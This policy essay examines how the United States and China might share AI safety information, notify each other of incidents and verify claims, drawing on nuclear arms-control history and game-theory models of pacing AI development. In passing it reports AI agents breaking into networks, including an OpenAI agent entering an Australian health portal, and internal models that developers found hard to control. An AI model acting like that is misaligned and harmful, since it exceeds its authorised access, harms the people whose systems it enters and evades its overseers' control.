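One of two later, much narrower offers came in the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025).

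The United States asked for no restraint in return for sharing the locks with the Soviet Union, because it gained directly if a Soviet officer could not start a war on his own. The objection to sharing them is that a safer weapon is easier to keep ready for use. According to RAND, American officials did not share the locks with Pakistan partly because they feared it would keep its weapons on higher alert once it had better control of them. RAND adds that years of contact between American and Soviet specialists had made sharing with the Soviet Union possible, and that Washington had no such history with Pakistan or China.

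Ronald Reagan made a far more ambitious offer at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, when he promised to share a planned shield against ballistic missiles with the Soviet Union. He compared the shield to the gas masks that countries had kept after banning poison gas. According to records of the meeting, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously. He said the Americans would not even share oil-drilling equipment or dairy machinery, and that sharing a missile shield would be a "second American revolution". The summit broke down over Gorbachev's demand that the United States confine its research on the shield to the laboratory.

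Gorbachev's argument was a good one, because a government that refused to sell milking machines had given no sign that it would hand over its most advanced weapons technology. Reagan was also promising to share the shield only after the Soviet Union had scrapped its missiles, when it could no longer threaten much if the shield never arrived. He would leave office in January 1989, years before any shield could be ready, and could not bind his successors. Even a sincere American government would have had a reason to hold back, because a country that knows exactly how a shield works can get through it more easily.

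### What the United States and China could share on AI

AI safety research looks like the modern equivalent of the locks, since each country would suffer if the other lost control of an AI system. Bucknall and colleagues checked four areas of joint work for four risks: advancing AI everywhere, helping the rival more than oneself, exposing other secrets, and giving the rival a chance to do harm.

They judged two areas the easier ones. The first is research on ways to verify claims about AI systems. Its main danger is that one side hides a flaw in a jointly built checking tool and later uses it to fake compliance. They suggest developing the tool in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. The second is agreeing on procedures, such as what counts as an AI incident, which mostly means writing down what both sides already know.

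The other two areas are riskier. Shared computing facilities could help train dangerous systems, and a partner could tamper with them. Joint testing may give the rival's staff access to the models. Sharing test methods can also help a rival make its models more capable. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers, and developers later built the instruction into some products.

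RAND is more cautious, even about safety research. Training a model on human ratings makes it follow its developer's values, whatever those are, and research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs. RAND therefore prefers non-technical exchanges. It thinks the United States could learn from China's three AI regulations, which all required some incident reporting when RAND wrote in January 2025.

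RAND itself raises the best objection to this caution, which is that Chinese researchers are good enough to find most of the same techniques eventually. It answers that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. That answer has become stronger since, but it applies to techniques that make models more capable. The United States would gain very little by withholding a method that only made Chinese systems safer.

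No government would give up a decisive technology in return for work on the safest topics, which Bucknall and colleagues chose because they transfer almost nothing of value. Such work may build the kind of contacts that made the nuclear locks possible, but securing restraint from China would take something it badly wants, such as chips or access to the best models. Stafford and Trager suggest letting a laggard use a system without showing it how the system works. The leader could cut off that access, as it could cut off reactor fuel, though the laggard might distil the model first.

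Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, would share everything. They think neither country will give up advanced AI, because that would mean losing the civilian benefits as well as the weapons. But a finished model is code, which the leader can copy for the laggard at almost no cost. If both countries always had the best model, neither could dominate the other. The danger is that one country would share an inferior model and keep a better one secret. To prevent this, they propose merging a top laboratory from each country, giving it more money and computing power than any competitor, and letting each government adapt the resulting model to its own values. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally.

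Even with the joint laboratory, either government could run a hidden project using everything its researchers had learned there. The laboratory would have to stay ahead of every such project, and each government would need some way of knowing that it was.

The United States would also see the offer very differently from China, because it leads in computing power and would lose most of its advantage in an even split. In Stafford and Trager's terms, Washington would agree only if it thought China might otherwise win. It tightened its chip rules in the autumn of 2026, which suggests it still prefers to widen the gap.

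## Announcing an AI breakthrough while withholding the model

A developer can publicly announce what it has built without sharing the technology with rivals. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at breaking into computers. It published a report of more than 240 pages on the model but at first let only about 50 organisations use it. This was the first time Anthropic had written such a report on a model it was not making generally available.

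### What Anthropic said and what it kept back

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

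Anthropic described these flaws only after the software's maintainers had fixed them. For many other flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text of a report. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the report, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can repeat the calculation, see that the codes match and know that Anthropic had already found the flaw in April. A discloser can use this technique to prove later what it knew, and when, without helping attackers in the meantime.

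Anthropic said much less about how it had built the model. Its *System Card* (2026), a long report published the same day, describes the training data in only a few general sentences. Anthropic also scored its models on a large collection of tests and found that they had lately been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the period. It interviewed the staff responsible, concluded that the advances came from human research with little help from AI, and withheld the details as "research-sensitive". Competitors could still infer that there were advances to find. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking skill to its general ability in programming and reasoning, which suggests that any developer whose models become good enough at ordinary programming will also have models that are good at hacking.

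Anthropic said it withheld the model for safety reasons. Attackers could use the same skill, and the company had no safeguards good enough to stop them. It expected other developers to have similar models before long, so it wanted the owners of important software to make repairs first. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, published by Anthropic, add that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and link those attacks together. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. The announcement was also good publicity, and Anthropic planned to charge its partners after giving them up to $100 million of free use.

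Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, which builds competing models. It gave access to more than 40 other organisations. In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Ten days later, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The department restored access on 1 July. In August, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a wider group of security teams (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

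### What a rival government could conclude

Beijing had outside evidence for Anthropic's claims. AISI ran its own tests and reported that Mythos could exploit software flaws unaided, work that takes human professionals days. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, who had access to the model, fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. Anthropic did roughly what Green and Long advised for clandestine capabilities, which was to show the effect and hide the mechanism.

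The announcement offered a rival government little reassurance. None of the named partners was Chinese. Anthropic wrote that it had been discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with American officials, and that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. The company promised restraint in selling the model but could not promise anything about what American intelligence agencies might do with it or a similar one. Truman's remark at Potsdam likewise described a power without saying how its owner would use it.

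However, Anthropic's repairs protect China too, because Chinese companies and ministries also run Linux. Once a flaw is fixed and users have updated their machines, nobody, including the Americans, can use it to attack them. Reporting a flaw therefore undermines any plan to exploit it, which makes it better evidence of defensive intent than a statement would be. The evidence is incomplete, since outsiders can't tell how many flaws Anthropic or the American government found and kept secret.

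### Alarm and a revived idea

The United States and China had tried to set up an emergency channel for AI before. At a 2023 summit in California, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden authorised talks, and delegations met in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said Beijing naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The two governments did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue but found them uninterested.

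In May 2026, a few weeks after the Mythos announcement, officials told the newspaper that before Trump's visit to Beijing, shared alarm over the model had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the channel. Sullivan thought the administration's attitude had changed within weeks. This is fairly good evidence that the announcement got the two governments talking, but weaker evidence that Mythos caused their September agreement. By then, swarms of AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, which gave both governments a more direct reason to want a channel.

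There are also signs that the announcement strengthened China's wish to catch up. *2028* quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists "were impressed by the model to the point of despair". Despair may instead lead a laboratory to turn to other work. Even before Mythos, the leaders of some Chinese laboratories were saying that they might never catch up because they lacked computing power.

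Neither remark shows that anyone in China spent more money or started a new project. Chinese developers were already trying to match American models, and American agencies were already accusing some of them of distillation. The announcement may have had a clearer effect in the United States. Five weeks later, Anthropic's *2028* cited Mythos as a reason to tighten controls on chips, and Washington tightened them in the autumn. Officials had other reasons, but a leading developer's announcement can widen its lead by persuading its government to hold the rival back.

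### What the two governments put in writing

At the Beijing summit in May, the US and China agreed to a new round of AI talks but announced few details, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They went further when Xi visited Washington in September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI here means AI in general, so the channel does not depend on anyone having built a system far more capable than people.

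China's foreign ministry published its own one-page account. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* calls the ministry's account light on details, but it also mentions the AI dialogue and the incident mechanism.

In November the two presidents met again at a summit in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, then told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Bessent also spoke that month about the two countries exchanging testing practices.

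| What officials announced | When | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, not AI, will control decisions to use nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Statements by both governments |
| New talks on AI safety | May 2026 | An announcement with few details |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | An American fact sheet and a Chinese statement |
| Exchange of testing practices | November 2026 | Bessent's remarks |
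| Humans always involved in military decisions made with AI | November 2026 | Bessent's remarks on television |

The last claim is the broadest of the five. "Military decisions" could mean a general approving a campaign or a soldier approving each shot, and without a written text each government can choose its own reading. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their opponents, which gives them a reason to choose the loosest reading. Even people who were in the room when Truman spoke briefly to Stalin soon disagreed about what was said.

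### How an incident channel would work

The September statements do not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. VOA interviewed specialists who described what the two governments would need.

Each government must first find out about incidents in its own companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both would need rules that make large AI developers report serious ones. China's main AI regulations already require some incident reporting, while the Trump administration has largely encouraged American companies to police themselves. Relying on companies to do so can leave a government uninformed for months. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, and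 the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A channel to Beijing would be no use if Washington learned of such a breach in a Chinese system three months late.

The governments would then have to agree on a threshold. Triolo suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country might be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to settle for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would detect problems earlier but produce far more notices, and each notice would reveal something to the other side about what American or Chinese agents can do.

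Someone has to receive and understand the notices. Triolo thought dedicated technical staff could work from the existing AI safety institutes or from new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both countries' leaders quickly.

Sisson divided incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks using AI, but a government could report an attack as an accident. Suppose American AI agents intrude on Chinese networks ten times in a year, and only one intrusion is accidental. If Washington reports that one honestly and passes off three of the nine deliberate ones as accidents, only one in four of its notices is true, and Beijing would have good reason to distrust any notice it received. Washington could support an honest notice by handing over the agent's logs, but they would reveal how the agent works and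 which security flaws it used. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect such details.

### The hotline and the notification agreements

Some officials and reporters have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev announced over Moscow radio that he would withdraw the missiles, partly because a broadcast was quicker. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a direct line. It carried typed text, which gave each leader an exact message and some time to think about it.

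Agreements in 1971 and 1988 added duties to report particular things.

| Arrangement | What each side tells the other | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | Whatever its leaders choose to send in an emergency | During the emergency |
| 1971 agreement on accidents | An unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon; unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems; planned launches beyond its own territory towards the other country | Immediately, or before a planned launch |
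| 1988 agreement on launches | The date, launch area and impact area of each long-range land-based or submarine-launched missile test | At least 24 hours before |
| 2026 US–China channel | AI incidents, not yet defined | Presumably afterwards |

So far, the 2026 channel most resembles the 1963 hotline, because it provides a line without specifying what anyone must send. If it set a threshold for reporting, it would resemble the 1971 accident clause. That clause served the reporting country's own interest, since a government whose warhead went off by mistake would badly want the other side to know it was a mistake. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a hospital in Shanghai, American officials would have the same motive.

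The two later agreements also required advance notice, which the 2026 channel does not. A missile launch is visible from space and easy to mistake for an attack, so announcing it a day ahead gives away almost nothing and spares both countries a false alarm. A rival can't see a breakthrough inside a data centre, so giving notice would tell it something it might not otherwise learn for months. Neither agreement obliged a country to reveal a new weapon before testing it, let alone while it was still in the laboratory. The United States therefore has no nuclear agreement of this kind to copy if it wants to warn China about the next Mythos.

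### An assessment with most of the evidence missing

A developer that discloses how fast it is advancing must also consider how competitors will use the information. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks in late summer and autumn of 2026 studying how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and about 15 interviews with staff. METR submitted a report of roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public.

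METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, and the findings did depend on it. Anthropic told METR it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

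Both reasons favour secrecy, so outsiders can't tell which one led to the decision. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. But the safety argument is reasonable, and it concerns an effect that the race models leave out.

The remaining findings are still informative. In the passages that the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as three. It thought most of the speed-up now came from using AI in research, was confident that growth in training compute had not caused it, and found no clear bottleneck ahead. A rival government that doubted whether AI could speed up AI research now has an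 informed outsider's opinion that it can. It does not have the roadmap, but that would probably have helped OpenAI and Google more than Chinese laboratories, because running large numbers of AI agents takes a lot of computing power.

Partial disclosure can also mislead. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A Chinese analyst who relied on the public version would have underestimated how fast the Americans were moving.

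### Stronger models that stay inside

Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for six weeks when it announced the model. It has kept later models internal for longer. METR's assessment refers to three unreleased models, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists as Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October, so Model 2 had been inside the company for at least three months when METR published. In informal polls and interviews, staff using the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People judge their own productivity badly, so the increase is more informative than the figure of 12.

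Anthropic had mentioned Model 2 in its August risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi considered several possible reasons for keeping it internal, including that a release might speed up competitors. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones and found them hard to control in internal tests. Some staff want to keep future models internal. That would stop outsiders from misusing or distilling them, but foreign governments would have to guess about systems that were speeding up development of the next generation. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

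### Keep the lead, or warn the rival?

Trump argued for saying little when he spoke to reporters after the September summit. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News. He said the American lead was a year or more, perhaps two. Estimates based on public releases put it at about half that or less, and even several months of hidden progress might not bring it to two years. A president who overestimates his lead will also underestimate what he could gain from talks now.

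Anthropic wants the United States to lead China in AI and also to hold safety talks with it. *2028* argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping distillation, and that AI safety talks with China would go best with such a lead. It also warns that a close race would tempt companies on both sides to release models without proper safety tests. Chris McGuire, a former American official, made a related point at a panel discussion reported by VOA, saying that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

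The race models partly support Anthropic, since in most of them a narrow gap is more dangerous than a wide one, but they are less encouraging about bargaining. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares technology only while it fears losing, so a two-year lead might remove the leader's reason to offer China anything. A wider gap would also give China more cause to fear a permanent defeat. *2028* answers this in part by denying that the contest has a finish line, but it also says that AI could soon change the balance of power among nations. The 1945 precedent also counts against Anthropic, since the atomic bomb did not make Molotov easier for Byrnes to deal with.

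Sceptics of talks also point to Chinese tactics. Remler rejects Beijing's claim that it is not interested in the most advanced AI, and the Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which China claims to be behind and wins concessions that Washington later regrets. This is a good reason for the United States to be careful about what it offers in return for restraint, but it is less relevant to warnings that don't require the United States to give anything up.

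Those who favour more contact argue mainly that it serves American interests. Jeannette Chu, who oversaw export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, said that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". *The Closing Window* comes closest to proposing advance notice, with regular updates on unreleased systems, but each government would be reporting on models that only a company's staff can see.

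The value of advance notice depends on how early it comes. If Washington had told Beijing about Mythos in February, China would have had six more weeks to hunt for the model and no way to protect itself, because nobody had yet repaired the flaws. If Washington had called the day before the announcement, as the 1988 agreement requires for a missile test, China would have learned only a day early what was about to become public. Washington could also have used that call to explain what it did and did not intend to do with the model, which Anthropic had no authority to say. Notice tied to an announcement would not cover models that companies never announce.

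## How a rival can check what it is told

If Washington had told Beijing about Mythos in February, Chinese officials would have had to decide how much of the message to believe. They could have asked to watch the model break into a test network, but no demonstration could have shown that Anthropic had nothing stronger.

A state can show that it has a capability by using it, but to show that it lacks one, it must produce a great deal of evidence, and some doubt remains. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call this an asymmetric burden of proof in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

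Most of the assurances that would calm a rival, such as "we have stopped" or "we are holding nothing back", are the harder ones to check. A cheat could say either too, so a rival that put the chance of a genuine halt at 30 per cent before the announcement should still put it at 30 per cent afterwards. If inspectors who would catch a cheat four times out of five then found nothing, the rival should raise its estimate to 68 per cent.

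### What else the inspectors learn

A rival could check what it is told by inspecting the other side's weapons programmes, but states have rarely accepted inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why states reach so few arms control agreements, because a state can let the other side inspect its programmes. With enough inspection, each side would see any cheating and respond, so neither would need to trust the other. But someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns what else is there and how to attack it.

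An agreement therefore works only if inspectors are likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, and if what they learn doesn't give their own side too large a military advantage. Suppose a state would gain 40 by cheating unnoticed and lose 60 if caught. Inspectors would need a better than 40 per cent chance of catching it to deter cheating. If the agreement would save the state 20 in arms spending, but inspections that thorough would expose weaknesses worth 25 to its enemies, the state will refuse them even if it never meant to cheat. It would accept a less revealing method that exposed weaknesses worth only 10.

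Refusing inspections is poor evidence of guilt. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed UN inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War because it expected the United States to use what they saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had banned weapons to hide. The obstruction left other governments unsure that the weapons programmes had ended, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to be sure Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count.

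During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. According to Harack and colleagues, they relied on their own satellites and intelligence to check every nuclear arms agreement before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Baruch Plan would have gone much further by opening Soviet mines and plants to foreigners. A state that is bluffing has an extra reason to refuse inspection. In 1961, inspectors would have found that Khrushchev had only four missiles.

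### A renunciation that nobody could check

In November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without asking for anything in return. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, extended the ban to every country that joined, and the Soviet Union was among the first. The convention provided for no inspections. A country that suspected another of breaking the ban could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

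The great powers accepted this partly because they had nuclear weapons and doubted that secret violations would threaten them much. Nixon reportedly said, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Harack and colleagues add that one of the main reasons the convention still has no formal verification system is that effective inspection would have meant examining civilian biotechnology companies and perhaps their trade secrets.

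The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer and employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect the plant. The best evidence came a decade later from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

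Some Soviet officials took Nixon's announcement for a trick, even though it was public and true and the United States gave up real weapons to honour it. Washington may have been partly responsible for their suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has written that American intelligence used double agents to feed Moscow false reports that the United States was still secretly working on biological weapons. Nobody has shown how much those reports influenced Soviet decisions, and Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons anyway. But a government that plants lies about its programmes, as Mahnken recommends in some cases, makes its honest announcements easier to dismiss.

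A site visit changed at least one mind. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy chief, toured former American weapons sites in December 1991. He later wrote that the visit convinced him the United States had no offensive programme, as Nixon had said 22 years earlier.

### Checking a warhead without learning its design

By the late 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing over nuclear cruise missiles on ships. A nuclear missile looks much like a conventional one, and the US Navy would not let outsiders near its missiles. In July 1989 American physicists from a private group and scientists from the Soviet Academy of Sciences ran a test aboard the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. The Americans placed a radiation detector on a launch tube containing a nuclear-armed missile. From the gamma rays it recorded, they could identify plutonium and enriched uranium without opening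 the tube. A Soviet team also detected the warhead's neutrons from a helicopter flying tens of metres away.

The Black Sea experiment showed that outsiders could confirm a warhead's presence. It was less useful for confirming a warhead's absence, because heavy shielding can block much of the radiation. The measurement also revealed more than the inspectors needed to know. The Americans learned from traces of another uranium isotope that some of the warhead's uranium had once been in a reactor, which revealed something about how the Soviet Union made its bomb material. The American government took no part in the experiment. In 1991 the two countries settled for annual declarations about these missiles, without inspections.

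Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way round the problem in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). "Zero-knowledge" is a term from cryptography for a proof that reveals nothing except that the claim is true. Marbles are an easy way to see how it works:

1. Alice has two closed cups and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number.
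2. Each cup holds 37, so she secretly puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets.
3. Bob chooses which cup to empty into which bucket. He counts 100 in both, and learns only that the cups were equal.

If the cups held 37 and 30, Alice could put 63 and 70 in the buckets so that each pair adds up to 100. But Bob chooses which cup goes with which bucket, and half the time he would count 107 and 93. Her chance of fooling him in five rounds out of five would be one in 32.

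To check a warhead, inspectors fire neutrons through it and through one they know to be genuine. The host has secretly preloaded the detectors with the negative of the image it expects, and the inspectors choose which detector goes behind which warhead. If the warheads match, both detectors fill uniformly and show no image. If the one being checked is a fake, a pattern appears.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea in computer simulations, and researchers later tried a version on metal blocks. No treaty uses it. The inspectors would need to be certain that their reference warhead was real, perhaps by taking one at random from a deployed missile. Still, the proposal shows that an inspection can sometimes be made more convincing without revealing more.

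### How soon a rival must find out

In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind's, Demis Hassabis, both said they would favour slowing AI development if everyone else did too. Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In September he called for pacing, meaning advancing no faster than safety work allows, provided rivals do the same. Such an agreement depends on how soon each side would notice the other cheating.

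*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models this problem with two firms. Each firm can develop its technology at any speed up to a maximum. Safety research raises a threshold at a fixed speed below that maximum. Deployed technology is safe up to this threshold. Above it, a disaster may happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits. Each firm sees what the other has built only after a deployment lag, L, so a firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead for that long before its rival notices and starts racing too.

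The result depends on five quantities. The values here are illustrative.

- **α = 1** is how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit. One more unit of capability multiplies profit by about 2.7.
- **β = 0.5** is how strongly the rival's capability lowers it. One more unit on the rival's side cuts profit by 39 per cent.
- **g = 0.5** is the speed of safety research, here half the top speed of development.
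- **r = 0.6** is impatience. Money that arrives one unit of time later is worth 55 per cent as much.
- **λ** is the hazard, or the rate at which disasters strike above the threshold. At λ = 0.35 the chance of one in a unit of time is 30 per cent.

Pacing for ever is worth P = 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 2.86 times a firm's current profit. Cheating that the rival never noticed would be worth 1/a, where a = λ + r − α + βg. Cheating that the rival noticed at once would be worth 1/b, where b = λ + r − α + β. Pacing can last only if L is no longer than the critical lag L*, at which cheating and pacing are worth the same:

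L* = (1/a) × ln[(1/a − 1/b) / (1/a − P)]

| Hazard λ | Cheating, never noticed | Cheating, noticed at once | Pacing | Critical lag L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6.67 | 2.50 | 2.86 | 0.60 |
| 0.35 | 5.00 | 2.22 | 2.86 | 1.30 |
| 0.45 | 3.33 | 1.82 | 2.86 | 3.86 |

In the middle row, a firm that cheats for 1.3 units of time before its rival notices builds a lead of 0.65 units of capability. The rival can then race but never closes the gap, and the lead raises the cheat's profit 38 per cent above what it would earn in a level race. As the hazard rises, that extra profit becomes less likely to last, so the rivals can tolerate a longer lag before cheating is noticed.

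Monitoring makes a difference only at intermediate hazards. With these values, if the hazard λ is below 0.25, cheating is worthwhile even when the rival notices immediately. If λ is 0.5 or more, fear of disaster is enough to sustain pacing however long the rival takes to notice cheating. So a government that thinks advanced AI is fairly safe will not agree to pace it just because inspectors could catch cheating. Even when cheating would be noticed soon enough to sustain pacing, a race remains possible, because a firm that expects its rival to race does best by racing too.

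One unit of time is how long a firm working at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability. If that is a year, the three critical lags are about seven months, 16 months and just under four years. If it is three months, the shortest lag is less than two months. Anthropic has kept at least one model internal for longer than that.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a model earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. In practice, Anthropic's internal models were already speeding up its research. This makes hiding a model more rewarding than in their theory and suggests a shorter critical lag, although the danger of an accident inside the laboratory has the opposite effect.

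### Why faster detection can first make things worse

A rival may also doubt that the other side would ever stop, however good the monitoring. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that can each stop developing permanently. The danger ends only when both have stopped. Each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, and "trust" is the odds it assigns to the rival not being that type. When one firm stops, the other finds out after a random delay.

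With low trust, neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain. With medium trust, both firms stop together if each expects the other to, but otherwise they race for ever. With high trust, a firm is willing to stop first and count on its rival to follow, so two firms that are both willing to stop are unlikely to race for ever.

Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it also makes it cheaper to keep going until the rival has demonstrably stopped. If both firms prefer to wait for proof, neither stops and the proof never comes. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, where each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at about 8 per cent, improving the monitoring has this effect:

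| Average time before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What two willing firms do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 units | Stop together, or race for ever |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 units | Race for ever |
| Less than 0.56 units | Each is willing to stop first, so they probably stop |

With the values in that example, the setback occurs only if each firm puts the chance of a willing rival between about 7 and 12 per cent. But racing is so dangerous in that example that a disaster is expected within one unit of time. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1 and the firms are less patient (r = 0.3 instead of 0.1), the same formulas give a range of 57 to 70 per cent, a plausible level of trust between real rivals. So a half-built monitoring system could undermine an agreement to stop on a fixed date, although a fast enough one would support the agreement.

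The model probably exaggerates the risk of stopping first, because stopping is permanent in the model. A real laboratory could start work again if its rival did not follow.

### What outsiders can check about AI today

An inspector looking for a warhead knows what kind of object to look for. Someone inspecting an AI programme has to find out which calculations the chips are doing, because the chips that train a dangerous model also run harmless ones. How much an outsider can currently learn depends on the claim being checked.

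| What the rival makes claims about | What outsiders can check | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Its computing power | The size of large data centres, from satellite photographs, and roughly how many chips they hold | Small or hidden sites |
| Its large training runs | Reports from spies, staff and whistleblowers | A run split between sites or disguised as ordinary use |
| Its internal models | Whatever the developer lets evaluators test | A better model that it keeps back |
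| Its research methods | Published papers and what spies or former staff report | Most of the rest |

Computing power is the easiest to check because chips are physical and few companies can make the best ones. Suppose sales records show that a country has a million advanced chips, and its rival has confirmed what 950,000 of them are doing. A secret project can then have at most 50,000, unless the country has smuggled in or secretly made more. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check where exported chips are by timing their replies to trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a hundredth of a second is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The paper suggests using export controls to test such methods before any treaty depends on them.

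Training runs are harder to rule out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a state could divide a large run between several innocent-looking data centres, and that better algorithms keep lowering the computing power a given model needs. Harack and colleagues think random checks could deal with divided runs. If a state split a run into 1,000 pieces and inspectors examined one in every 100 small jobs, they would almost certainly examine at least one piece, though they would still have to recognise it as part of a larger run.

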